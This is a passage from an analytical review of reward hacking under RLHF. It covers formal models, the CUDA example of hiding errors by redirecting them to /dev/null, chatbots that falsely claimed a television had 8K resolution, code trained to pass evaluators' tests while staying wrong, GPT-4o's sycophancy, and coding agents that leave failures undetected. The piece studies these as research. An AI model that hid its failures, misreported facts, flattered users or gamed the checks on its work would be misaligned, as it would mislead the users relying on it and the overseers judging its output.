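Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designer's best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. An optimizer rewarded only for revenue and engagement would end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

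That is a loss of about 30%, which is bad but not a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an attribute to its minimum may not even be a mistake, since the minimum might be tolerable. They need two further conditions to guarantee severe harm. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains. In the import example, the worst outcome is that every malformed row disappears, which does little harm if there are three such rows and a great deal if they make up half of the file.

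The theorem also assumes complete optimization, with no penalty for moving away from the starting point. A KL penalty stops the process earlier, at 23% or 45% in the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the optimizer can leave the omitted attributes unchanged. A person can also make steady progress by repeatedly revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the time, provided the optimizer wastes nothing and does not move too fast. But their model assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world before each revision. A rater who sees an import finish, but not that records are missing, has no reason to revise the objective.

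### A fixed budget of effort

Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model (1991) describes a similar problem in employment. A worker divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure performance on only some of them. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays its teachers by test results may get less of whatever the tests leave out.

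Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems trained against a reward. An output has N qualities, and the evaluation covers K of them. The AI system has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities, and each extra unit of effort improves a quality by less than the unit before. Let v be a quality's true importance and r its weight in the reward. A number a between 0 and 1, which they call the "alignment gap", measures how far the reward, rather than the user's real goals, governs the system's behaviour. (They write it as λ, which here stands for the KL penalty.) The system then acts as if a quality's importance were

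a × r + (1 − a) × v if the evaluation covers it

(1 − a) × v if it does not

Their distortion index, D, divides this by the true importance:

D = a × r/v + (1 − a) for an evaluated quality

D = 1 − a for an unevaluated one

Unevaluated qualities always have the lowest D. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never receive more effort than in the ideal allocation, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal whenever a is above zero.

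Suppose an output has one visible and one hidden quality, each with a true importance of 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting the effort evenly gives the highest total value. If the reward gives the visible quality a weight of 1 and the hidden quality a weight of 1 − a, then when a is 0.5, the visible quality gets 80% of the effort and total value falls by 5%. When a is 0.9, the visible quality gets 99% of the effort and total value falls by 23%.

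When the budget is fixed, only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so D is more useful for comparing qualities with each other than for judging one alone. Wang and Huang interpret a D above 1 as too much effort and a D below 1 as too little, but this doesn't follow. If the reward's weight on the visible quality drops to 0.8 and a is 0.5, that quality's D is 0.9, yet it gets 76% of the effort instead of half.

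A developer can estimate r by measuring how the reward model's score responds to each quality, and v by asking experts. But all unevaluated qualities have the same D, so a developer cannot use the index to tell which hidden defect to worry about. The developer also has to name a quality before measuring its r.

The model also predicts that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can many pairs of tools, such as when one tool's output becomes another's input. If every pair matters, 5 tools create at least 15 qualities to check, 20 tools create 210, and 50 tools create 1,275. A team that adds three checks per tool could cover all 15 qualities with 5 tools, but only 29% of them with 20 tools and 12% with 50.

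Counting qualities in this way makes evaluation look weaker than it is. A single test that compares the rows in the file with those in the database catches any lost row, whichever tools caused the loss. Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that a single overall score gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But a single score equal to the true value would also have a K of 1, and a system optimized against it would neglect nothing. The distortion comes from qualities that don't affect the score, not from having fewer scores than qualities.

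### Optimizing how good things look

The two models above leave out the rater's beliefs, but a rater who can't see a defect may still suspect it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. Apart from some random noise in the choices, the rater makes no other errors.

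If the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons finds the policy that maximizes how good things look to the rater on average. That policy may differ from the one that is truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that when neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the best-looking policy must show at least one of two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the truly best policy, and raters overestimate its results by more.
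- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate its results by less, but the policy achieves less of what they want.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained both failures to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* using the example of a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice the work is overjustification, because it takes longer and interrupts their television. Neither definition requires an AI system to intend anything or to model what people believe. Trial and error is enough to produce both failures if training rewards whatever earns approval.

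In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction, "2>/dev/null", that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. People dislike concealed failures more than open ones, by an amount r.

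The rater sees only the log. If it records a failed CUDA installation, the rater values the attempt at 1 − 5 = −4. If it mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have failed and concealed the failure, which is worth −4 − r. Let p be the rater's suspicion of the second explanation. The silent log then looks worth

1 − p × (5 + r)

This is higher than −4 whenever p is less than 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, the threshold is 0.5. A rater who thinks there is a 40% chance of a concealed failure values the silent log at −3, and so prefers it to an honest report of failure. A concealed failure is actually worth −9. Even considerable suspicion does not prevent concealment, because the alternative is a failure the rater knows about.

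Greater suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Suppose CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing, so the attempt is worth −1 on average and the agent should stop after the driver. If p is above the threshold, stopping looks like concealment. The policy then learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and log the result, because that is the only way to avoid looking dishonest.

The import example has the same structure. Output A doesn't report any bad rows, but there may have been none, so a rater who half-suspects a swallowed error may still prefer it to Output B, which reports problems.

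Lang and colleagues tested the example in a small simulation with an artificial rater, and the learned policy switched from concealment to honest logging at the predicted threshold. They also tried telling the learning algorithm exactly what the rater would believe after seeing each log. In three of four cases, this produced the best policy where ordinary RLHF did not, although they attribute one of the three to luck. Doing the same with real raters would require first finding out what they believe. Even then, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons based on such logs can show how people value the two cases separately.

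Emmons told Filan that these failures would not occur if raters' beliefs about the results were always accurate. Good reasoning alone does not make beliefs accurate, since even a perfect reasoner cannot tell what happened in a room without a camera. He also sees overjustification as partly a hopeful sign, because training that rewards good appearances gives an AI system a reason to reveal good work as well as to conceal bad work. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, described in the next section, as evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when human evaluators have limited time.

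### Hidden defects that gain nothing

In all these models, a hidden defect spreads because it comes with something that raters can see and reward; being invisible only removes the penalty for the defect. If the swallowed error in the count did not change the reward, it would stay at 10% for every λ. If it usually came with clumsier code that lowered the reward by 0.1, its rate would fall to about 4% at λ = 0.1.

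A defect can become more common without looking any better than correct work if it replaces a visible failure. Suppose that on an easy task, 70% of the base policy's outputs are correct, 25% fail visibly, and 5% fail in a way that looks like success. Strong optimization removes the visible failures, and hidden failures rise only to 6.7%. On a hard task where 1% of outputs are correct, 94% fail visibly, and 5% fail invisibly, the same optimization raises hidden failures to 83%. Raters score correct work and hidden failures equally on both tasks, but the base policy rarely produces correct work on the hard one.

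Good habits work against this pressure. A programmer who checks inputs carefully tends to write code that crashes less and loses fewer records, so training against crashes might reduce both problems. We can estimate how much this could help by splitting the base policy's imports into two equal groups. Careful imports have visible defects 10% of the time and hidden defects 5% of the time, while careless ones have them 50% and 15% of the time. The overall rates are still 30% for visible defects and 10% for hidden ones.

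If the hidden defect brings no advantage, strong optimization now reduces its frequency from 10% to 8.6%, because avoiding visible defects favours the careful group. If it still brings the advantage of 0.2, its frequency rises to 20% at λ = 0.2 and 41% at λ = 0.1, instead of 23% and 45%. The benefit is modest because half of the careless imports have no visible defect, and because careful imports that swallow an error also score 0.2 higher. It would be larger if nearly all careless imports had a visible defect.

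### Whether neglected qualities really decline

Fixed-effort models assume that improving one quality uses up resources that another needs. That seems plausible for a short answer, where space is limited, or for a rater's attention. It is less obvious for a language model, which can write a longer answer or learn a skill that improves several qualities at once.

Recent experiments in which an AI judge scores answers against a rubric allow a partial test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% concerned correctness or what to leave out.

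Three stronger AI models then compared the medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

This result came from training with an accurate judge supplying the reward, so misapplied criteria cannot explain most of it. A weaker judge made the decline in overall quality roughly twice as large. The pattern fits the prediction that optimization sacrifices what the reward omits, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational. Longer answers also contained more claims, and so had more chances to be wrong. The judges found these defects as soon as they stopped following the rubric, so the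 defects were not hidden from everyone.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found both decline and improvement. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general chat, its total rubric score rose while its score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. The rubric included these criteria but gave them little weight, so a quality can decline even when the reward includes it. When they trained the model on science questions instead, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a separate exam of difficult science questions, rose from 36% to a peak of 44%. Rubric training therefore improved an ability that the reward did not measure directly.

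They then combined the criteria differently, grouping them into broad dimensions, comparing answers within each dimension, and giving the dimensions equal weight. Total rubric scores rose almost exactly as before, but average accuracy on the science exam late in training was 50% instead of 41%, and the chat model kept its answers more concise. At least in these experiments, the rubric score could rise about as much with less damage to the neglected qualities.

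A fixed budget therefore describes these models poorly, although training can still favour a shortcut when a better solution exists. Training can favour hidden defects in code if the shortcut is easier to find than code that looks equally good and also preserves the records.

### Why a penalty needs a detector

An obvious response is to penalize the defect directly, using the minimal reward correction derived by Shapira and colleagues. Under their Theorem 6, the penalty is zero if training would not make the behaviour more common. Otherwise, it returns the behaviour exactly to its rate under the base policy. Of all the policies that keep the behaviour at or below that rate, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that unrestricted training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the policy would learn from the reward.

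The penalty for the swallowed error in the count is 0.2 at every λ, and it keeps the rate at 10%. The theorem assigns a separate penalty to each prompt, which would be impractical for a real model. But Shapira and colleagues show that a single penalty for all prompts can hold the average rate at its starting level.

Either version requires a way to detect which outputs have the defect. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues suggest asking a language model, training a small classifier, or using a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the policy's internal activations. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the answers selected by best-of-n less sycophantic. They warn that any real detector will make errors, and that a policy optimized against it may exploit those errors.

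When a detector works reasonably well, the gain can be large. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addressed the flaw that Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubric training. Ryu, Kim and colleagues split each answer into units of about one sentence and had an AI grader decide whether each unit was factually correct and contributed something necessary. Sentences that addressed the same criterion shared its credit, so repetition earned little. The reward was a harmonic mean of the share of good sentences and the share of the rubric that the answer covered. With equal weights, an answer that covers 90% of the rubric but has only 10% good sentences would score 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average.

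Judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's 10.6% of the time with the standard reward and 68.0% of the time with the new one. With the new reward, the answers covered about as much of the rubric and were much shorter. This method works because the grader can recognize many padded or false sentences, but it doesn't penalize errors that the grader accepts as true.

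A swallowed error that raters miss is harder to penalize, because the detector has to find what they could not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of swallowed errors and never raises a false alarm, and the developer makes the penalty so large that training eliminates every case the detector catches. The undetected errors make up 2% of the base policy's outputs, and each still receives the extra 0.2 in reward. At λ = 0.1, training raises them to 14% of outputs, more than the base policy's total swallowed-error rate of 10%. At λ = 0.05, it raises them to 55%.

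To keep the total at or below 10%, the share of defects that the detector misses must be no more than

e^(−0.2/λ)

The detector must therefore catch at least 86% of swallowed errors at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.05. Stronger optimization requires a better detector, even if the policy never learns to produce kinds of defects that are new to the detector.

Such a detector may still be possible, because raters could find these defects if they had more time and information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick judgements with a smaller number of slower ones based on full information. For the import, an engineer could run a few hundred of the assistant's programs on deliberately damaged files and count the missing rows. This takes much longer than reading the code, but the engineer could use the results to train a detector for the remaining programs and to measure how many swallowed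 errors it misses.

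## Experiments that reward immediate approval and measure what follows

If the argument is right, a model trained on judgements made at delivery should win more approval while its outputs turn out no better, or worse. Testing this requires measuring both what people first think of an output and how it works out. Researchers have measured both for shopping advice and short programs. In a third case, OpenAI released a ChatGPT model that users had liked in tests, then began withdrawing it within days.

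### Advice that customers regretted

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer picks one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's vegan menu. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. Every customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the cheapest option that meets it.

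Each visit gets a "true utility" score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and supplied the training labels. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store with the better service. In the immediate feedback setting, it chose the better store right after the conversations. In the "partial hindsight" setting, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

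In the shop, training Llama-2-7B against a reward model fitted to the immediate labels raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered true utility to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

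Training directly on the immediate comparisons, without a separate reward model, did less damage, with a true utility of −0.51. Reinforcement learning may have exploited the labels more fully, but the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

The transcripts show how the chatbots earned their ratings. In one, a customer asks for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The list gives no resolution for the $1,010 model, but the chatbot trained on immediate feedback describes it as 8K, and the customer buys it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommends the $1,438 model, which is 8K.

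Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half with each version. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
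|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two chatbots' first ratings is only about a third of its standard error. A developer who collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, even though one gave much worse advice. The first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

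The human study had no group using the untrained model, so it can't show whether training on immediate feedback made the advice worse. The simulations do show a decline. Training on shopping conversations also had some effect on unrelated tasks. On a test of spotting false answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

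### Why a simulated outcome can help

A chatbot can earn a good immediate rating by giving good advice or by making the customer expect too much. If raters see a simulated outcome before they rate, they no longer have to predict it, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the rating. This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, which a developer can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

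The simulation can be useful even when it is inaccurate. If it gets the result wrong for one purchase in five, a suitable television will still appear suitable 80% of the time and an unsuitable one only 20% of the time, so honest advice scores higher on average. Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model did, but true utility still reached +0.12, compared with +0.18 when the larger model ran the simulation.

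Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator always overrated one brand, the chatbot could learn to steer customers toward it. If the simulator had no information about what a catch-all handler does to malformed rows, it would predict no problems for the company after either Output A or Output B. For software, developers can often avoid this problem by running the program on a damaged file instead of simulating the result.

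Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead raters need to see. Suppose raters see the first N steps after the conversation and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Let R be the true difference between two outcomes in total reward to the user, where γ is the user's discount factor per step. The probability that raters choose the first outcome then lies between σ(R − E) and σ(R + E), where

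E = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

E is the largest difference that the unseen steps could make. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by 1 and γ is 0.9, E falls from 9 at N = 0 to 3.1 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50. For more patient users, with a γ of 0.99, N must be about 750 to bring E down to 0.05.

Because E is only an upper limit on the error, seeing further ahead can make a particular judgement worse. In the import example, a rater shown the first week would see Output A finish every night without reporting a problem, while Output B kept producing lists of bad rows. Nobody would discover the missing invoices until the spring. This rater might prefer A more strongly than one who had seen no outcome.

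### Uninformed raters, not impatient ones

Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, produced the training labels in these experiments. To check the labels, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same store as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are a small sample. If the true rate of agreement were 80%, all ten would still match about 11% of the time.

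A more important limit is that these raters were not discounting anything. In the model where w is foresight × concern × patience, the customers had full concern because they were judging their own purchase. Patience hardly mattered, since the human participants finished the whole study in about five minutes. They rated bad advice highly because they couldn't see the feature list, which left them with almost no foresight about the facts the chatbot misreported.

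The television lacked 8K resolution before anyone bought it, so the customer's later disappointment came from a fact that was hidden at the time of the rating. Liang and colleagues distinguish their work, which concerns wrong predictions about the future, from Lang and colleagues' theory of raters who see only part of what happened. In the shop example, however, the two problems largely overlap, because the customer predicts wrongly for lack of that fact.

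Partial hindsight can still leave some defects hidden. In one failure the paper reports, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and would like the cheapest one. Two models qualify, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommends the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer buys it. The simulated customers behind its training labels learned whether their own purchase was suitable, but not what else they could have bought, so they couldn't tell if they had overpaid. A third version of training, "oracle hindsight", gave the simulated customer the full set of outcome information.

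Real users also revise their opinions after a day or two, according to a small field study in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots, then asked again when a related email arrived. Over two weeks the researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

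The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities on only eight people. The email only prompted users to reflect and was not evidence that they had acted on the advice. About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, where the consequence may be a grade the student has not yet received. Some ratings also rose. One participant rated an answer as more accurate after reading several papers. The study fits the premise that immediate ratings leave out later drawbacks, but the researchers trained no model on either set of ratings.

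### Programs that pass the evaluator's tests

An earlier experiment is closer to the import example because it concerns code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems from a public benchmark. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

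The researchers first watched people check such programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The training reward imitated this by giving a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

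Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one.

After the model's training, evaluators approved a share of its programs that was 14.3 percentage points higher, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they approved 47.9% of the trained model's programs, up from 29.6% before training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

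The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who could not follow the code tested it instead. In one example, an untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

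As in the earlier calculation for a hard task, the model only had to produce fewer of the wrong programs that evaluators could recognize.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the model on the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the evaluators' mistaken approvals increased much less. This suggests that most of the problem came from the limited reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

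The defects were present when the evaluators judged the programs, and they didn't have to think about the future. The experiment therefore tests whether training favours faults that evaluators miss, and provides little evidence about whether people underweight later harms. Because the researchers wrote the reward by hand, it also doesn't show that a reward model would learn the same weakness from human choices.

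Wen and colleagues tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe on the model's internal activations. The same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model trained with the limited reward, it did little better than guessing. A developer who wants to penalize hidden defects would therefore need to test a detector on defects that arose in ordinary training, not just on planted ones.

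### A dispute over the evidence

Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Training the model against a reward model built on preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site raised approval by 9.4 points with almost no gain in accuracy. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after training, up from 46.7% before.

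*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in this experiment's code. During training, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens, or word fragments, of stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. Because the policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognize it, little was left to reward except a persuasive argument.

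They reproduced the original drop in accuracy, then gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts. They also had this model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that we can learn little about standard RLHF from the experiment, though they accept the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The experimenters replied that the limited information, which their paper had not mentioned, was deliberate because real judges often can't check a long document.

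Despite the dispute, the original result still illustrates what can happen when a judge has no access to the relevant facts, which is when a defect stays hidden. But the policy did not have those facts either, so it was not choosing convincing answers over correct ones. The corrected experiment shows that optimization can favour accuracy when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can check it.

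The programming experiment had milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Longer programs risked losing their endings, so the model had an incentive to write compact code, which may explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result, but they did not repeat the experiment or any of the human evaluations, so its main finding remains plausible but unreplicated.

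### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company combined several training changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to memory and the use of more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably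 amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A reward gap can explain why changes that seem harmless alone might do this together. Suppose the primary signal gives flattering answers a total score 0.10 lower than frank ones, and each of three changes raises flattering answers by 0.04. Flattering answers are still 0.06 behind after any one change, but 0.02 ahead after all three. If both kinds of answer start out equally common and λ is 0.01, the best policy flatters users 0.25% of the time after one change and 88% of the time after all three. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

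OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not say that the thumbs signal alone had made the model sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, comes closer to the argument about later harms. In it, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

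Users who click thumbs-up will bear the consequences of the advice themselves, so indifference to someone else cannot explain their ratings. They may have discounted the consequences, failed to foresee them, or enjoyed the answer without considering whether it was good advice. OpenAI's accounts don't show which of these explanations is right or how users fared after following the advice.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the added reward. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product, and the results were positive. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. In Liang and colleagues' study, immediate ratings also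 failed to show that one chatbot was worse.

However, once the model was in wide use, OpenAI recognized the problem in about two days. Sycophancy is easy to notice across many conversations, even though it is hard to penalize through ratings of single answers. When import code hides an error, there is no such pattern to notice until somebody compares the database with the original file.

### Which premises the cases support

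The shopping experiments offer the most complete support because they trace the effect from uninformed judgements through a reward model and a trained policy to the user's loss. They support the first premise only for raters who cannot foresee that loss, and provide no evidence about raters who foresee it but care too little. The field study of delayed ratings supports the first premise more directly, since trust fell more often than it rose, but it had only eight participants.

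The programming experiment mainly supports the fourth premise, that the pressure concentrates on defects raters can't detect. The GPT-4o update gives some support to the third, because changing the mix of rewards changed behaviour widely, but too many things changed at once to measure the contribution of immediate user approval. Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n test better isolates the step from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't measure any later harm.

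None of these studies varies w alone. Liang and colleagues compare customers who know almost nothing about the relevant feature with customers who learn the truth. Wen and colleagues compare a reward that ignores most of the tests with one that includes them all. Both comparisons are close to changing w from 0 to 1, so they show that giving a consequence no weight can do serious damage, but not that a weight of 0.8 would.

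The missing experiment could be run in the shop, because the researchers know every product's features and price. They could generate labels from simulated raters who count 100%, 80%, 50% or none of the loss from an unsuitable purchase, then train the same chatbot on each set at several values of λ. If false claims about products became common at 80%, a slight discount would be enough to cause them. If false claims appeared only when raters counted almost none of the loss, the main problem would be what raters cannot see.

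## Whether code written by AI agents shows the predicted pattern

Technical debt is the extra future work that programmers create when they choose a quick solution over a sound one. Ward Cunningham coined the term in 1992. He compared code that is not quite right to a loan, and the extra work it adds to every later change to interest. Output A, the import that ignores its errors without reporting them, is a small example.

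Code is a good test of the argument because people usually accept a change within hours or days, while its maintenance can go on for years. Version control keeps a dated record of every change, and researchers can run new tests on old versions. They can therefore measure the problems a change causes later instead of asking someone to predict them.

### The same task from two starting points

An agent may fail a later task because it inherited bad code or because the task is hard. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running each later task twice, with the same agent and tests. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. One run starts from the code that the project's developers wrote in the earlier steps, and the other starts from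 the agent's own earlier changes.

The agents never see the tests. The researchers kept only sequences in which the developers' own code passes the tests of every earlier step, except where the developers later changed the behaviour on purpose. So if a test from an earlier step fails in an agent's run, the agent's code is responsible.

The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks. In the last three columns of the table, a task counts as solved only if all earlier tests also pass.

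| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved (points) | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

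In all ten combinations of system and model, agents solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. This is unlikely to be chance, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The loss also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

Part of the 14-point gap follows from the definition, since an agent that inherits a failing test must fix it to get credit. But inherited failures also made the new task harder. Weighted by their number, the tasks that started with inherited failures account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points.

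In one example, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch, a file describing changes to code, from a string. It split the string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. Its next task was to make another part of the same library accept strings. The agent found its own faulty method, reused it and failed again. When it started the second task from the developers' version instead, it used their method and passed.

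When the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. The estimate was +2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +6.1, which excludes all but a very small loss. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a moderate disadvantage remains possible.

### Undetected failures rather than awkward code

Pan and colleagues found little sign that agents write code that works but is tangled and slow to extend, which is what training might produce if raters neglect maintenance. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. The researchers also measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none predicted when those changes would hinder the next task. The earlier changes do hinder later work, but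 mostly through failures that the agent left undetected, so the argument should mainly predict such failures rather than tangled code.

This fits the fourth premise, that the pressure concentrates on hidden defects, but only some of these failures would have been hidden from a rater. In 28% of cases the agent had produced no valid change, which a rater would surely notice. In 26% the tests failed on missing names or mismatched function definitions, sometimes perhaps because the tests relied on names the developers had chosen. In 38% the code ran but gave wrong results. These cases are most like the import, and in them agents starting from the agent-written code still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks than agents starting from the developers' code.

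The failures may also reflect a lack of skill, because an agent that can't solve a task will leave failures behind however its developers trained it. No combination of system and model solved more than 53% of the first tasks, and stronger models than these two are now available.

Code that passes its tests can still be unsafe to build on. In a scheduling library, an agent had to make old code work under Python 3. The developer had defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code relied on the missing names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

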